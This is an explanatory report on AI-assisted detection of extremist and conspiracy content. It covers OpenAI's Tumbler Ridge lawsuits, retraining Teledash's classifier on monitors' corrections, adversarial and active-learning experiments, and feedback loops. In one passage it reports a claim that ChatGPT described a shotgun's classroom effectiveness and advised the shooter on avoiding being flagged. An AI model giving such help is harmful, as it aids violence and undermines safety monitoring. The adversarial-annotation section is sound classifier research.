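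Support services also need their own threshold for contacting the police. A counsellor who learns of a plan to kill someone has to decide whether to break confidentiality, and people may avoid a service if they think every conversation could reach the police. Referring a user to support therefore moves part of the decision to people with more relevant training, who can talk to the user before deciding.

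### The lawsuits and the sealed chats

By November 2026, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting. David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, blamed the company for the September suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

OpenAI and Altman asked the federal court in California to dismiss all 41 suits on 18 November. They argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots and that they had no duty to warn the police, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). One plaintiff had invoked psychotherapists' duty to protect other people from a dangerous patient. OpenAI replied that this standard should not apply to it, according to Field's *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*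 (2026). Dukić and colleagues take a position between the two, arguing that lawmakers should learn from clinical rules on disclosure without simply giving AI companies a clinician's duties.

The company also wants the cases heard in British Columbia. It argues that the police officers, mental health workers, school officials and much of the evidence about causes are there, where a Californian court cannot subpoena them, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is due to hear that request on 17 December. The province's own suit may also depend on politics, because its government lost an election. On 19 November the departing attorney general, Niki Sharma, urged the incoming premier to continue the case.

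OpenAI says in a court filing that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three from November 2025. According to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026), the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and had advised Van Rootselaar on how to avoid being flagged. Both claims can be true, because a person can discuss a classroom without naming a school. Judging the June 2025 decision would require knowing which messages the reviewers had at the time.

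That is still hard to find out. OpenAI has asked the court to keep the full history sealed, saying disclosure could affect the RCMP's investigation. The province and the school district object that this would hide more than 4,000 pages, and propose blacking out only the sensitive parts. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has separately ordered the company to produce documents, and OpenAI is challenging that order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

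### Judging a rule by one shooting

A sound rule for calling the police can still have terrible results, even though the decision not to call looks obviously wrong to anyone who knows about the shooting. Suppose that a company refers users to the police only if they have at least a 1% chance of attacking someone, and that it declines to refer 1,000 users who each have a 0.1% chance. Every one of these decisions is correct under the rule, yet there is a 63% chance that at least one of the users will attack. Journalists would then read that person's chats and find the warning signs, but they wouldn't see the chats of other users, some of whom might have written much the same things.

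One attack is still some evidence about the user's risk. If one reviewer had estimated that risk at 0.1% and another at 10%, the attack would be 100 times more likely under the higher estimate. This would strongly support the higher estimate if someone had chosen the account for study before the attack. But Van Rootselaar's account is well known because she attacked, so the attack is much weaker evidence for the higher estimate.

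The case is better evidence about procedure. OpenAI considered a user dangerous enough for about a dozen employees to discuss, and banned her, but didn't notice her second account until after the shooting. That was a failure regardless of the risk she posed in June. The dispute over who rejected the alleged recommendation is also a good reason to record each reviewer's judgement, the final decision and who made it. Dukić and colleagues recommend such records for all escalating high-risk conversations.

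Hindsight also affects OpenAI's statement that it would report the account today. The people who rewrote the rules knew the new version had to cover this case, and it is easy to write a rule that covers one known attacker. It is harder to determine how many other people OpenAI would report to the police under the new rules.

An independent team could answer this with the accounts OpenAI flagged in June 2025. It would give threat assessors the chats from several hundred of those accounts, including Van Rootselaar's up to the date of the ban, with identifying details removed. The assessors would apply the old and new criteria without knowing what any of the users did later. If her account ranked near the top, the decision not to refer her would be very hard to defend. If it ranked in the middle, any rule that would have referred her to the police would also have referred hundreds of other users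 in the sample.

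## Turning monitors' corrections into a retrained classifier

Fernandez and Alani wanted to retrain classifiers on more routine feedback than the one disastrous case that led OpenAI to rewrite its referral criteria. In *Civil Society in the Loop*, Pustet and colleagues plan how staff at German civil society organisations could provide such feedback by correcting the conspiracy theory labels in Teledash, the Telegram monitoring tool that some of them helped to design. Detecting conspiracy theories is related to detecting radicalisation but is a separate task. The procedure for extremist posts would be much the same.

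The plan is untested. Steffen and Mihaljević write that by 2026 the prototype had a classifier with feedback and annotation functions, but they do not report retraining it on anyone's corrections. The project's public code page, ARAI-Telegram, has no retraining results either, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of the classifier before and after retraining.

### The classifier they started from

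The corrections would go to a classifier called TelConGBERT. Pustet, Steffen and Mihaljević (2024) trained it on messages from public channels that opposed pandemic restrictions, in *Detection of Conspiracy Theories Beyond Keyword Bias in German-Language Telegram*. An interdisciplinary team labelled 3,663 messages, drawn at random from about 100 channels and posted between March 2020 and December 2021. About 36% contained a conspiracy theory.

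The random draw was unusual because most earlier teams had collected posts containing chosen keywords. A classifier trained on such posts can score well just by recognising the keywords, which is little help to someone monitoring a whole channel. For the same reason, the researchers did not count a post as a positive example if it only mentioned a theory, for example in a hashtag.

They started with a small German language model from the BERT family, then trained it further, first on text from the same field and then on 2,759 of the labelled messages. On 345 test messages, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for conspiracy posts was 0.79, compared with 0.75 for a version that skipped the middle step. A CSO could repeat that step on new messages without asking its staff to label them.

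The researchers then labelled two samples of later messages from a much wider range of channels.

| | Original test | December 2021 to March 2022 | April 2022 to July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy posts in the sample | 33% | 11% | 13% |
| Precision | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Recall | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Other posts wrongly flagged | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| F1 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The lower base rate in the later samples can explain the fall in F1 without concept drift. With its original recall and false positive rate, TelConGBERT would have had an F1 of about 0.63 on the first later sample and 0.66 on the second, and it did slightly better on both.

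The best sign of drift is the fall in recall from 0.82 to 0.70 between the two later samples, but this is weak evidence. Each sample contained fewer than 90 conspiracy posts, and the researchers deliberately chose harder channels for the second. A team that monitored only F1 might retrain a classifier unnecessarily.

Corrections could still be valuable, because the classifier makes a large number of mistakes. When the researchers ran it on 2,358,751 messages from 215 channels, it flagged 11.74% of them, or about 277,000. If its precision was 64%, as in the later samples, about 100,000 of those flags were wrong. Nobody could correct them all by hand, so the classifier has to generalise from the few that people correct.

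### From a correction to a new version

The plan is a cycle:

1. The tool shows each post in the search results with a yes-or-no label and a confidence score.
2. A monitor who disagrees with a label marks it as wrong without leaving the search results. The software stores the correction with the original label and information about its context.
3. The stored judgements grow into a reference set, which developers use both to improve the classifier and to test it.
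4. The software compares new messages with the training data to detect concept drift.
5. Developers retrain the classifier or, if the tool uses a large language model, revise its instructions.
6. They test the new version on judgements that they kept out of the training data.
7. They release it in stages, for example to a few users first.
8. Monitors correct the new version's labels, and the cycle starts again.

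Pustet and colleagues leave many details open, including what information to store with each correction. The record should include at least the date, the classifier version, the score it gave and the definition the monitor was applying. If the organisation later narrows its definition of a conspiracy theory, some old corrections will be wrong, and developers will need a way to find them.

They also do not say how the software should measure drift. A simple comparison of vocabulary would flag drift whenever the channels moved on to a new subject, such as an election, even if the classifier still worked well. It could also miss drift when an innocent word acquired a coded meaning.

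Users may misunderstand the confidence score. In 2024, Pustet and colleagues asked three large language models to rate posts from 0 to 1, and the best cut-offs were 0.7 for GPT-4, 0.8 for GPT-3.5 and 0.85 for Llama 2. A score of 0.75 from GPT-3.5 therefore counted as a "no", although most people would read it as a fairly confident "yes".

### Fine-tuning or prompting

Developers can use the corrections in two ways. In fine-tuning, they train a small model on the corrected posts, which adjusts its internal numbers so that its labels match the corrections more closely. In prompting, they give a large language model written instructions with each post, and use the corrections to revise the instructions or the labelled examples in them, without changing the model itself.

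Suppose monitors keep correcting the labels on posts that quote a conspiracy theory to mock it. A fine-tuned model might need dozens of these corrections to learn to distinguish mockery from endorsement. With a prompted model, someone could add a sentence to the prompt saying that mockery doesn't count, and the change would take effect immediately. But they would have to check which other labels the new sentence had changed.

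Pustet and colleagues rated the two methods on a three-point scale. The ratings are their own judgement, not measurements.

| | Fine-tuning a small model | Prompting a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Control over behaviour | Very good, and results are reproducible | Limited |
| Consistency of output | Very good | Limited, and answers may come in a format the software can't read |
| Hardware | Very good, since the model is small | Limited to acceptable, depending on the model |
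| Adaptability to new tasks | Limited | Very good |
| Adaptability through user feedback | Acceptable | Limited |
| Human effort | Limited, because retraining takes technical skill | Acceptable, though someone must test each change |

Prompting is better at new tasks but worse at using feedback, probably because developers can train a small model on every correction they have, whereas a prompt has room for only some of them and someone has to choose which.

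In the 2024 tests, GPT-4 matched TelConGBERT's F1 of 0.79 when Pustet and colleagues gave it their own definition of a conspiracy theory and no examples. But the two models disagreed on 15% of the test posts, so a CSO that switched from one to the other would see roughly that share of its labels change, with no overall gain in accuracy.

Both models missed more conspiracy posts when the theory was only partly stated. A complete conspiracy theory has an actor, a strategy and a goal, but people on Telegram often mention only one and leave their readers to fill in the rest. TelConGBERT found 82% of the conspiracy posts that contained at least two of these elements and 61% of those with one. GPT-4 found 88% and 69%. Corrections to the labels of one-element posts would be especially useful, but these posts were also the hardest for the expert annotators to label, so monitors may disagree on the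 correct label.

Corrected posts can be added to a prompt as examples, but in a 2024 study, adding labelled examples made GPT-4 worse at identifying conspiracy posts. With 14 labelled posts and no definition, its F1 averaged 0.70 over ten different sets of examples, compared with 0.75 when it had neither examples nor a definition. With the examples, it found 89% of the conspiracy posts, but only 59% of the posts it flagged were conspiracy posts. Half of the examples were conspiracy posts, which may have made it flag too many. Instructions also had unpredictable effects. GPT-3.5 scored highest when the researchers replaced the definition with Latin placeholder text, so a better definition may not produce better labels.

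In *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media* (2026), GPT-4o mini did best of a dozen models that received no examples, with an F1 of 0.90 on 150 expert-labelled posts. In *Belief Is All You Need* (2025), a fine-tuned model, RoBERTa-large, scored between 0.85 and 0.87 on Telegram messages from Singapore. The scores are not comparable, because the first team used its model on posts it had already found with keywords, while the second had a dataset in which exactly half of the messages were conspiratorial. Neither score is a good guide to how well a model would do on a German channel where one post in eight is conspiratorial. These models are also old now, and the results may not hold for current ones.

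A small CSO with sensitive data would probably do better with a fine-tuned model for a category it monitors every day. Prompting a large model is more useful for a new category, such as threats, for which the CSO has no training data. Monitors could correct the large model's labels for some months, and developers could then train a small model on the corrections. Groups working in other languages may be able to start with existing data. *Mute Cods*, by Laken, Marino and colleagues, presents 5,750 Telegram messages in English, Dutch, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese.

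### Why corrections make a good classifier look bad

People are more likely to react to a wrong label than to a right one, which Pustet and colleagues call negativity bias. Suppose monitors see 1,000 labels, of which 900 are right. If they mark 60% of the wrong labels and confirm 5% of the right ones, their feedback will cover 60 wrong labels and 45 right ones.

| | Marked | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
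| Right labels | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Wrong labels | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

The feedback consists of 45 confirmations and 60 corrections. Judged by this feedback alone, the classifier would appear to be right 43% of the time (45 ÷ 105), but the true figure is 90%.

If the developers know how often people mark each kind of label, they can undo the bias by dividing each count by its marking rate:

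right labels = 45 ÷ 0.05 = 900

wrong labels = 60 ÷ 0.60 = 100

accuracy = 900 ÷ (900 + 100) = 90%

The result depends heavily on the assumed marking rates. If the developers assumed that monitors confirmed 10% of right labels instead of 5%, they would calculate 450 right labels and an accuracy of 82%. If they assumed 2.5%, they would calculate an accuracy of 95%. They wouldn't need the 5% figure if the software counted how many labels people had seen. The 60 corrections would still imply 100 wrong labels, and the other 900 would have to be right.

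They would still need to know the 60%, which is hard to find out because nobody has checked the labels that monitors left unmarked. Someone would have to judge a random sample of labels and count how many of the wrong ones the monitors had marked. But that sample would show the classifier's accuracy directly, without the correction. The marking rates would be useful only for estimating accuracy in later months, and by then they may have changed. Monitors might mark many labels in the first week and hardly any during a busy election campaign.

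Monitors may also correct some kinds of mistake more often than others. Suppose the 100 wrong labels consist of 60 false positives and 40 missed conspiracy posts. A false positive is easy to notice, so monitors correct 80% of those (48) but only 30% of the misses (12). False positives then make up 80% of the corrections, although they are only 60% of the mistakes. A classifier retrained on these corrections could learn to flag too few posts, which would be a serious problem for an adviser who assesses threats.

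This problem would be much worse for rare extremist material. In the earlier example of a million accounts, reviewers would correct thousands of false flags but almost never come across the five accounts the classifier missed.

### Reading silence as agreement

Pustet and colleagues suggest two remedies for the shortage of confirmations. One is a separate screen where users rate every post in a representative sample, though this takes them away from their normal work. The other is to infer agreement when a user sees a post but does not mark it, perhaps giving more weight to a click than to scrolling past.

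In the example, counting silence as agreement gives 940 right labels out of 1,000, or 94%, which is much closer to the truth than 43%. But the estimate rises when people pay less attention. If tired monitors marked only 20% of the wrong labels, the estimate would be 98%. Counting silence as agreement also harms training, because the 40 wrong labels that nobody noticed would go into the training data as correct, and the classifier would become more confident in the mistakes that people tend to miss.

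The software would also have to record which users had seen which posts. Pustet and colleagues acknowledge the technical and privacy problems but do not discuss them in detail. For a CSO that monitors the far right, such a log could be dangerous. It would show which employee was reading about which activist and when, and a hostile litigant or a hacker could obtain it. Employees might not want their manager to see it either. The software could store only the total number of views for each post, but then it could not weight one person's attention differently from another's.

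The sample is the better remedy because it takes less time than it seems to. At 20 seconds per post, rating 200 random posts takes a little over an hour and gives the classifier's accuracy to within about four percentage points. Only about 25 of those posts would contain conspiracy theories, which is too few to measure recall well, so the sample should include extra posts that the classifier flagged or nearly flagged. Developers can correct for these extra posts exactly because they chose the proportions. Ideally, the screen would hide the label until the user had answered, to keep automation bias out of the reference set.

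Pustet and colleagues also mention triage as an option for future work. Triage would produce no feedback on the classifier's confident mistakes, so the organisation would still need the random sample.

### When monitors disagree

Under the plan, an explicit correction takes precedence over no response, and disagreements between users may go to a separate screen for somebody to resolve. Disagreements would be common if two people judged every post. The annotators of TelConGBERT's training data had a kappa of 0.7, which means they disagreed on roughly 14% of posts if each of them called about 36% conspiratorial.

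TelConGBERT's labels differed from the reference labels on 13% of the test posts. Experts would probably also disagree on some of these posts, and feedback will not remove those disagreements. Corrections are therefore unlikely to raise F1 from 0.79 to 0.95.

Whoever resolves a disagreement should be able to correct a slip, leave the post as disputed or change the written definition, as the AI4Dignity team did after its Kenyan fact-checkers disagreed.

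But the screen may stay almost empty even when monitors disagree a lot. If two monitors each mark about one post in ten, they will often mark different posts. One could be treating every mention of the "deep state" as a conspiracy theory while the other requires an explicit plot, and the software would never detect the conflict. Their corrections would enter the training data despite following incompatible standards. An organisation could find such disagreements by having all monitors rate the same 50 posts a few times a year.

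### Testing the new version

Pustet and colleagues want developers to set aside part of the reference set for testing. This works well if the set is representative, but a set made of user feedback over-represents the old version's mistakes. In the example, the old version is right on 45 of the 105 marked labels. A new version with the same 90% overall accuracy but unrelated mistakes would get about 94 right, so accuracy would appear to rise from 43% to 90% although the classifier was no better.

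For fine-tuned models, Pustet and colleagues also propose staged releases or A/B tests, where some users get the old version and others the new one. Few CSOs have enough staff for an informative A/B test. Reliably detecting a rise in accuracy from 90% to 92% would take over 3,000 judged labels in each group.

Running both versions on the same recent posts and judging only the posts on which they differ takes less of monitors' time. Because the label is either yes or no, exactly one version is right on each of those posts. Suppose the versions differ on 100 of 2,000 posts, and monitors who can't see which version gave which label agree with the new one on 65 and the old one on 35. The new version has made 30 fewer mistakes, a gain of 1.5 percentage points in accuracy, and the judging has taken about half an hour in total. False positives and misses should also be counted separately, since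 an organisation might reject a version that was more accurate overall but missed more conspiracy posts.

The plan does not set a retraining schedule. At the marking rates in the example, monitors would have to see about 26,000 labels to produce as many judgements as TelConGBERT's original training set contained, which would take six months for an organisation that read 1,000 posts a week. A useful update might need far fewer judgements, but weekly retraining would mostly add noise.

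Prompt changes can take effect immediately, but Pustet and colleagues say that developers must still monitor them and need rules for managing prompts. Those rules should cover who may edit prompts and require a record of every version, because a single edit could otherwise change thousands of labels without anyone knowing why.

### Local computers and shared corrections

Pustet and colleagues recommend small or distilled models for both methods, to protect sensitive posts and avoid expensive hardware. A distilled model is a small one trained to imitate a larger one. Pustet and colleagues report that the 2024 experiments with OpenAI's models cost about $500, though prices have changed since then. A CSO using a paid service would have to pay again whenever it changed the prompt and relabelled its archive.

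Retraining TelConGBERT is harder than running it on an ordinary computer, and takes skills that most of these CSOs do not have. A university partner could do the retraining, but unless it worked on the CSO's own machines, the corrected posts would have to leave the CSO. That would weaken the privacy case for a local model.

Each CSO would install its own copy of the tool and so collect its own small set of corrections. Pustet and colleagues suggest research into sharing labelled data or federating models. In federated training, each organisation trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to the model's internal numbers to a central server, which combines them. The posts stay with the organisation, although an attacker can sometimes reconstruct parts of the training data from the changes.

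Federation does not resolve differences in how groups define their labels. Suppose one group labels any post hinting at a hidden Jewish elite as a conspiracy theory, while another labels such posts as antisemitism and reserves "conspiracy theory" for claims about a specific plot. If both groups' corrections carry equal weight, the shared model will give these posts conspiracy-theory scores near 0.5, which suits neither group. Pustet and colleagues say that sharing would require strong governance to deal with such differences, but do not describe what that governance would involve.

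A partial solution is to share most of the model but give each organisation its own final layer, which assigns the label. Each organisation would then benefit from the others' material on new slang and symbols but keep its own definitions. Before choosing between this and a single shared classifier, the organisations could label the same 200 posts and see how often they agree.

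## Experiments on whether human feedback improves detection

Pustet and colleagues have not yet reported whether monitors' corrections improve Teledash's classifier. Other researchers have tested similar kinds of feedback for detecting hate speech, personal attacks and antisemitic slang, all of which overlap with extremist content. None of these experiments followed a person over time, which radicalisation detection in the full sense would require.

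### Writing posts to fool the classifier

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, paid people to write posts that a hate speech classifier would misjudge, then retrained it on what they had written. The team started with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and trained it on 11 existing English datasets. These held 468,928 entries, 22% of them hateful or toxic. Twenty trained annotators then worked on the project over four months, for £16 an hour. There were four rounds, each with the same steps:

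1. Annotators typed posts into a web page and saw at once whether the classifier had misjudged them.
2. Other annotators checked the new posts, and experts settled the doubtful ones.
3. The team retrained the classifier on a mixture of the new posts and the earlier data.
4. The next round began, with the new version as the one to fool.

From the second round on, half of the entries were altered copies of other entries. Annotators changed as little as they could to reverse the correct label, for example by adding "not" to an attack on Muslims. In the last two rounds, they also took ideas from real hateful websites. The finished dataset has 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful.

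The table gives the share of entries that the classifier misjudged in each round.

| Round | All entries | Hateful entries | Harmless entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

The overall error rate halved, even though the annotators were getting better at fooling the classifier. But part of the fall after the first round may come from a change in material, because only later rounds included altered copies, which annotators wrote without seeing the classifier's prediction. Between the second and fourth rounds, the classifier made far fewer mistakes on harmless posts but missed about as many hateful ones as before, so those rounds would have done little for an adviser who worries most about missed threats.

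Vidgen and colleagues also kept a tenth of each round's entries for testing, and took about half of these from annotators whose work was not in the training data. They had found in the second round that scores dropped substantially on posts by such annotators. On the fourth-round test, macro-F1 rose from 61 for the original classifier to 76 for the last one, which had not yet been trained on any fourth-round posts.

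The improvement was uneven. Adding the first-round posts did not change the score on the fourth-round test and lowered the third-round score from 66 to 63. Adding the second-round posts raised the fourth-round score to 75, and adding the third-round posts raised it by only about one more point. A classifier trained on the second-round posts alone, without the nearly half a million older entries, also scored 75. The altered copies are a likely reason, but the later tests also contained altered copies, so the second-round data may have prepared the classifier specifically for that kind of test.

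The team's other test was HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short entries covering 18 kinds of hateful expression and 11 kinds of harmless text that resembles it. Its designers had interviewed 21 NGO workers about what to include. Accuracy rose from 60% for the original classifier to 95% for the last. The improvement was again uneven, since the first retraining made the classifier worse on the harmless entries. HateCheck is not fully independent of the training data, because the second-round instructions pointed annotators to many of the weaknesses it tests. Vidgen and colleagues add that a good score rules out particular faults but does not prove general ability.

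The experiment is good evidence that people can find a classifier's weaknesses and that retraining can repair some of them. It did not include a classifier retrained on the same number of ordinary new labels, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the annotators' efforts to fool the classifier. It also did not test the retrained classifier on randomly chosen real posts, most of which would be harmless.

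### Why mistakes teach more than random posts

A standard classifier learns from a labelled post by adjusting its internal numbers. Let p be the probability it gives that the post is hateful, and let y be 1 if the correct label is "hateful" and 0 if it is "harmless". The push that the post gives to the classifier's score is proportional to

y − p

If a hateful post already scores 0.99, the push is 0.01 and the classifier learns almost nothing. If the post scores 0.10, the push is 0.90, which is 90 times as strong. When a classifier judges nine in ten random posts correctly, reviewers find one of its mistakes in every ten posts they label, whereas the annotators in the first round produced more than five. *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes the general method as finding the few samples that a model fails to recognise, labelling them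 and training on them.

Altered copies also help keep a classifier from relying on single words. If most of a dataset's posts about Muslims are hateful, a classifier can score well by treating the word "Muslims" as a warning sign. This doesn't work when each hateful post is paired with a harmless copy that contains the same word.

The drawback is that a wrong label on a difficult post influences the model as much as a right one, and difficult posts are the ones people dispute. As the entries became subtler, agreement between the people checking them fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

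### Letting the classifier choose what people label

Writing posts to fool a classifier takes skilled staff. Active learning is cheaper, because the software picks existing posts for people to label. It usually picks the posts whose classification is least certain. If the classifier gives three posts probabilities of 0.03, 0.52 and 0.96, a person labels the one at 0.52.

Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, tested this on two datasets that people had already labelled, one of personal attacks on Wikipedia and one of abusive or hateful tweets. They hid the labels and revealed each one only when the software selected that post. From each dataset they made three pools of 20,000 posts, with 50%, 10% and 5% abusive posts respectively. The software began with 20 posts found by keyword, then selected 50 more at a time and retrained after each batch, up to a total of 2,000 labels.

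The table shows macro-F1 for a small pre-trained language model.

| Pool | All 20,000 labels | Best result with up to 2,000 | Labels needed for 90% of the full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 50% abusive | 0.920 | 0.920 | 170 |
| Wikipedia, 10% abusive | 0.859 | 0.866 | 170 |
| Wikipedia, 5% abusive | 0.807 | 0.855 | 220 |
| Tweets, 50% abusive | 0.939 | 0.938 | 170 |
| Tweets, 10% abusive | 0.904 | 0.902 | 220 |
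| Tweets, 5% abusive | 0.844 | 0.856 | 300 |

With a tenth of the labels, the model matched or beat the full-data score in four pools and came within 0.002 of it in the other two. It did better with fewer labels when abuse was rare because the software kept selecting abusive posts for labelling, which made the training set more balanced. These scores slightly overstate performance, since each is the best from about 40 successive versions of the model. The figure of 170 labels is also less impressive than it sounds, because it refers to reaching 90% of the full-data score. In the Wikipedia pool with 5% abuse, that means an F1 of 0.73 instead of 0.81, and many more mistakes.

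Unlike Vidgen and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues compared their method with labelling the same number of randomly chosen posts. Choosing posts the model was uncertain about always did better, but on the Wikipedia pools where abuse was rare, it saved only 100 to 150 labels in reaching the 90% mark and raised F1 by two to four percentage points. Most of the saving came from using a pre-trained model, which learned quickly even from random posts. For a small organisation, a good starting model therefore matters more than the method of choosing posts.

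Extremist material is usually much rarer than 5%. At one post in 1,000, a pool of 20,000 would contain only 20 extremist posts, and the software would depend heavily on the keywords used to find the first examples. The method can also miss new coded phrases, because the classifier may give a post containing one a probability of 0.02 and never send it for human review. The datasets contained mostly explicit abuse, so the experiments hardly tested this problem.

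Both experiments used small models from around 2019, whereas a developer today might prompt a large language model instead. Human labels still helped the 2024 models in the test on Indian extreme speech, but that test only compared labels with no labels. It did not examine whether labelling difficult examples helps more than labelling random ones.

### Experts and software searching for coded antisemitism

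People can also supply terms that a program would never query on its own. Researchers on American University's *Unmasking Antisemitism* project look for coded terms on social media sites with little moderation. According to *Uncovering coded antisemitism online takes both human expertise and AI automation* (2026), an article in The Conversation by the project's three leaders, the project began with 46 terms from the American Jewish Committee's glossary, and trained researchers found 24 more. The team also built an app that picks out words that are common in a post but rare on the platform. The app then checks whether the surrounding text resembles the text around known antisemitic terms.

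Melillo, Emami and colleagues, in *Seeking optimal Human/Machine collaborative practice in antisemitic terminology detection*, describe a contest the project held in March 2024. Three teams searched posts from the previous two months for new antisemitic terms. One team had three people without special software, another had one researcher running the software, and the mixed team had a researcher running the software and an expert checking its suggestions. A term counted as a success if it was antisemitic, newly emerging and present in at least 20 posts during March.

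| | People | Software | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms submitted | 59 | 129 | 40 |
| Successes | 10 | 15 | 12 |
| Precision | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Recall | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| F1 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Hours of human work | 28 | 45 | 41 |

The recall figures are too high because they are based only on the 32 successful terms that the teams found between them, and exclude any they all missed. The software's precision is also too high, because the three experts cut its original list of 815 terms to 129 before the scoring. If they discarded no good terms, the F1 score of the original list was about 0.04.

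Expert input therefore measurably improved the list of terms. The evidence that a mixed team beats experts alone is weaker. The mixed team found two more successful terms but spent 13 more hours, so the experts found slightly more per hour. There was only one team of each kind, and the members of the human team also judged all the results, including their own. A better argument for combining the methods is that they found mostly different terms, since only five of the 32 appeared on more than one list.

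The contest scored lists of terms without testing how well they detected relevant posts, and even a good term can flag many irrelevant ones. Internet users adopted "skype" as a code word for Jews in 2016, and the project used it as one of 24 terms to collect posts for the contest. It brought in about 21,000 of the 47,186 posts (45%), and the great majority were about the video-calling program. A detector that flagged the word would have produced thousands of false positives. To find out whether the experts' terms help, researchers would have to train one classifier with posts containing them and another without those posts, then compare both on later posts drawn at random.

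"Skype" also shows how quickly training data can go out of date. Measuring this requires testing an unchanged classifier on random samples from successive months, which the same people label under the same definition. The later TelConGBERT samples came from different channels, so they cannot separate the effect of time from that of the channels.

### The posts that nobody reviews

All these methods depend on someone seeing the posts the classifier gets wrong, but in many working systems reviewers see only flagged posts. Suppose a monitor collects 10,000 posts, of which 200 are extremist. Of those 200, 100 use an old slogan that the classifier recognises reliably, and 100 use a new code.

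| | Extremist, old slogan | Extremist, new code | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reviewed | 90 | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 90 | 9,700 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Even if the reviewers judge all 200 flags correctly, 90% of the extremist examples they add to the training data will contain the old slogan, although only half of all extremist posts do. The next version will probably produce fewer false positives, so it will look better to its users, who will not notice that it still misses most posts with the new code.

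The damage is greater if the developers treat every unflagged post as harmless. The training data would then contain 100 extremist posts with the new code, 90 of them labelled harmless, and the classifier would learn to associate the code with harmless posts.

The remedy is to also review a random sample of unflagged posts. Reviewing 1,000 posts at 20 seconds each would take about five and a half hours, and about nine of them would contain the new code, enough for an attentive reader to notice it. The monitor could then search for the code and label more examples. If extremist posts were as rare as the accounts of concern in the million-account example, reviewers would need other leads, such as users' reports or a list of terms from experts.

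### Runaway feedback

Missing labels do more harm when earlier results determine where people look next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves this for a simple model of software that tells police where to patrol. Each day, the software sends one officer to one of two areas, picking each with probability proportional to the number of crimes on record there. Any crime the officer finds is added to the record, while nothing is recorded in the other area.

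Suppose both areas have the same amount of crime and start with one recorded crime each. After a chance find in one area, the software sends the officer there more often, which leads to more finds. The software never detects that the areas have equal crime, and in the long run the first area's share of the patrols could settle anywhere between 0% and 100%, with every value equally likely.

If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, a fair division of patrols would be about 48% to 52%, but the second area eventually receives practically all of them. This can take a very long time. If each area starts with ten recorded crimes, and we ignore luck, the second area has twice as many on record as the first only after about 290,000 visits. With rates of 10% and 20%, it has ten times as many after only about 6,000 visits. Early luck and large differences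 are therefore more pressing problems than the final result for two nearly equal areas.

A radicalisation detector could create the same loop if analysts concentrated on the communities where they had confirmed the most flags. Much of the early research concerned jihadists on Twitter, so a detector built on it would start with far more records for Muslim users than for the far right. Analysts would then find more jihadists because they were looking for them, and retraining would reinforce the imbalance. The model also treats every recorded crime as real. If reviewers deferred to the detector and confirmed false flags, a community with no extremists could attract more and more attention.

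According to Ensign and colleagues, crime reports from residents weaken the feedback loop but do not remove it. User reports of posts would probably help in the same way, unless people reported some communities more readily than others. Ensign and colleagues also show that changing the data that goes into the software can prevent the loop. With two equal areas, sending the officer to a random area each day would reveal the true rates. An organisation that monitors extremists could likewise reserve part of its reading time for communities chosen without regard to earlier flags.

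People can also distort feedback deliberately. An organised group might report its opponents' posts as extremist or mark its own side's propaganda as harmless, and a system that retrained automatically would learn from both. This risk is greater on a public platform than in a tool like Teledash, where the users know one another. Developers can limit the damage by giving little weight to corrections from unknown users, checking sudden bursts of similar corrections, and testing each new version on labels from trusted reviewers before release.

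### Does giving feedback make people trust a program less?

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) reports the experiment that Nowack and colleagues cited in their police study. The researchers marked human faces in 90 photographs by hand, with mistakes in 18, and showed them to 153 participants as the work of a program. Some participants corrected the mistakes, believing that the program would learn from the corrections, while others only said whether each result was right. Those who made corrections trusted the program less and thought it less accurate, even when the results improved.

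A likely explanation is that people remember a mistake better after spending time repairing it. But the participants who made corrections also believed the program was learning, and either difference could have affected their trust. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, separated these two effects in an experiment with 107 participants, some of them from the original study. Believing the program was learning made no significant difference. Those who corrected mistakes were more likely to think the program had got worse. According to the abstract, feedback also lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but neither difference was statistically significant in this experiment.

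Two further experiments used text. A classifier sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks and listed the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants corrected the list, some only corrected the classification and rated the words, and others gave no feedback they thought the program would use. Trust and perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups among either the 144 crowdworkers or the 94 students. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting a matter of opinion feels less like repairing a fault. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in material and length.

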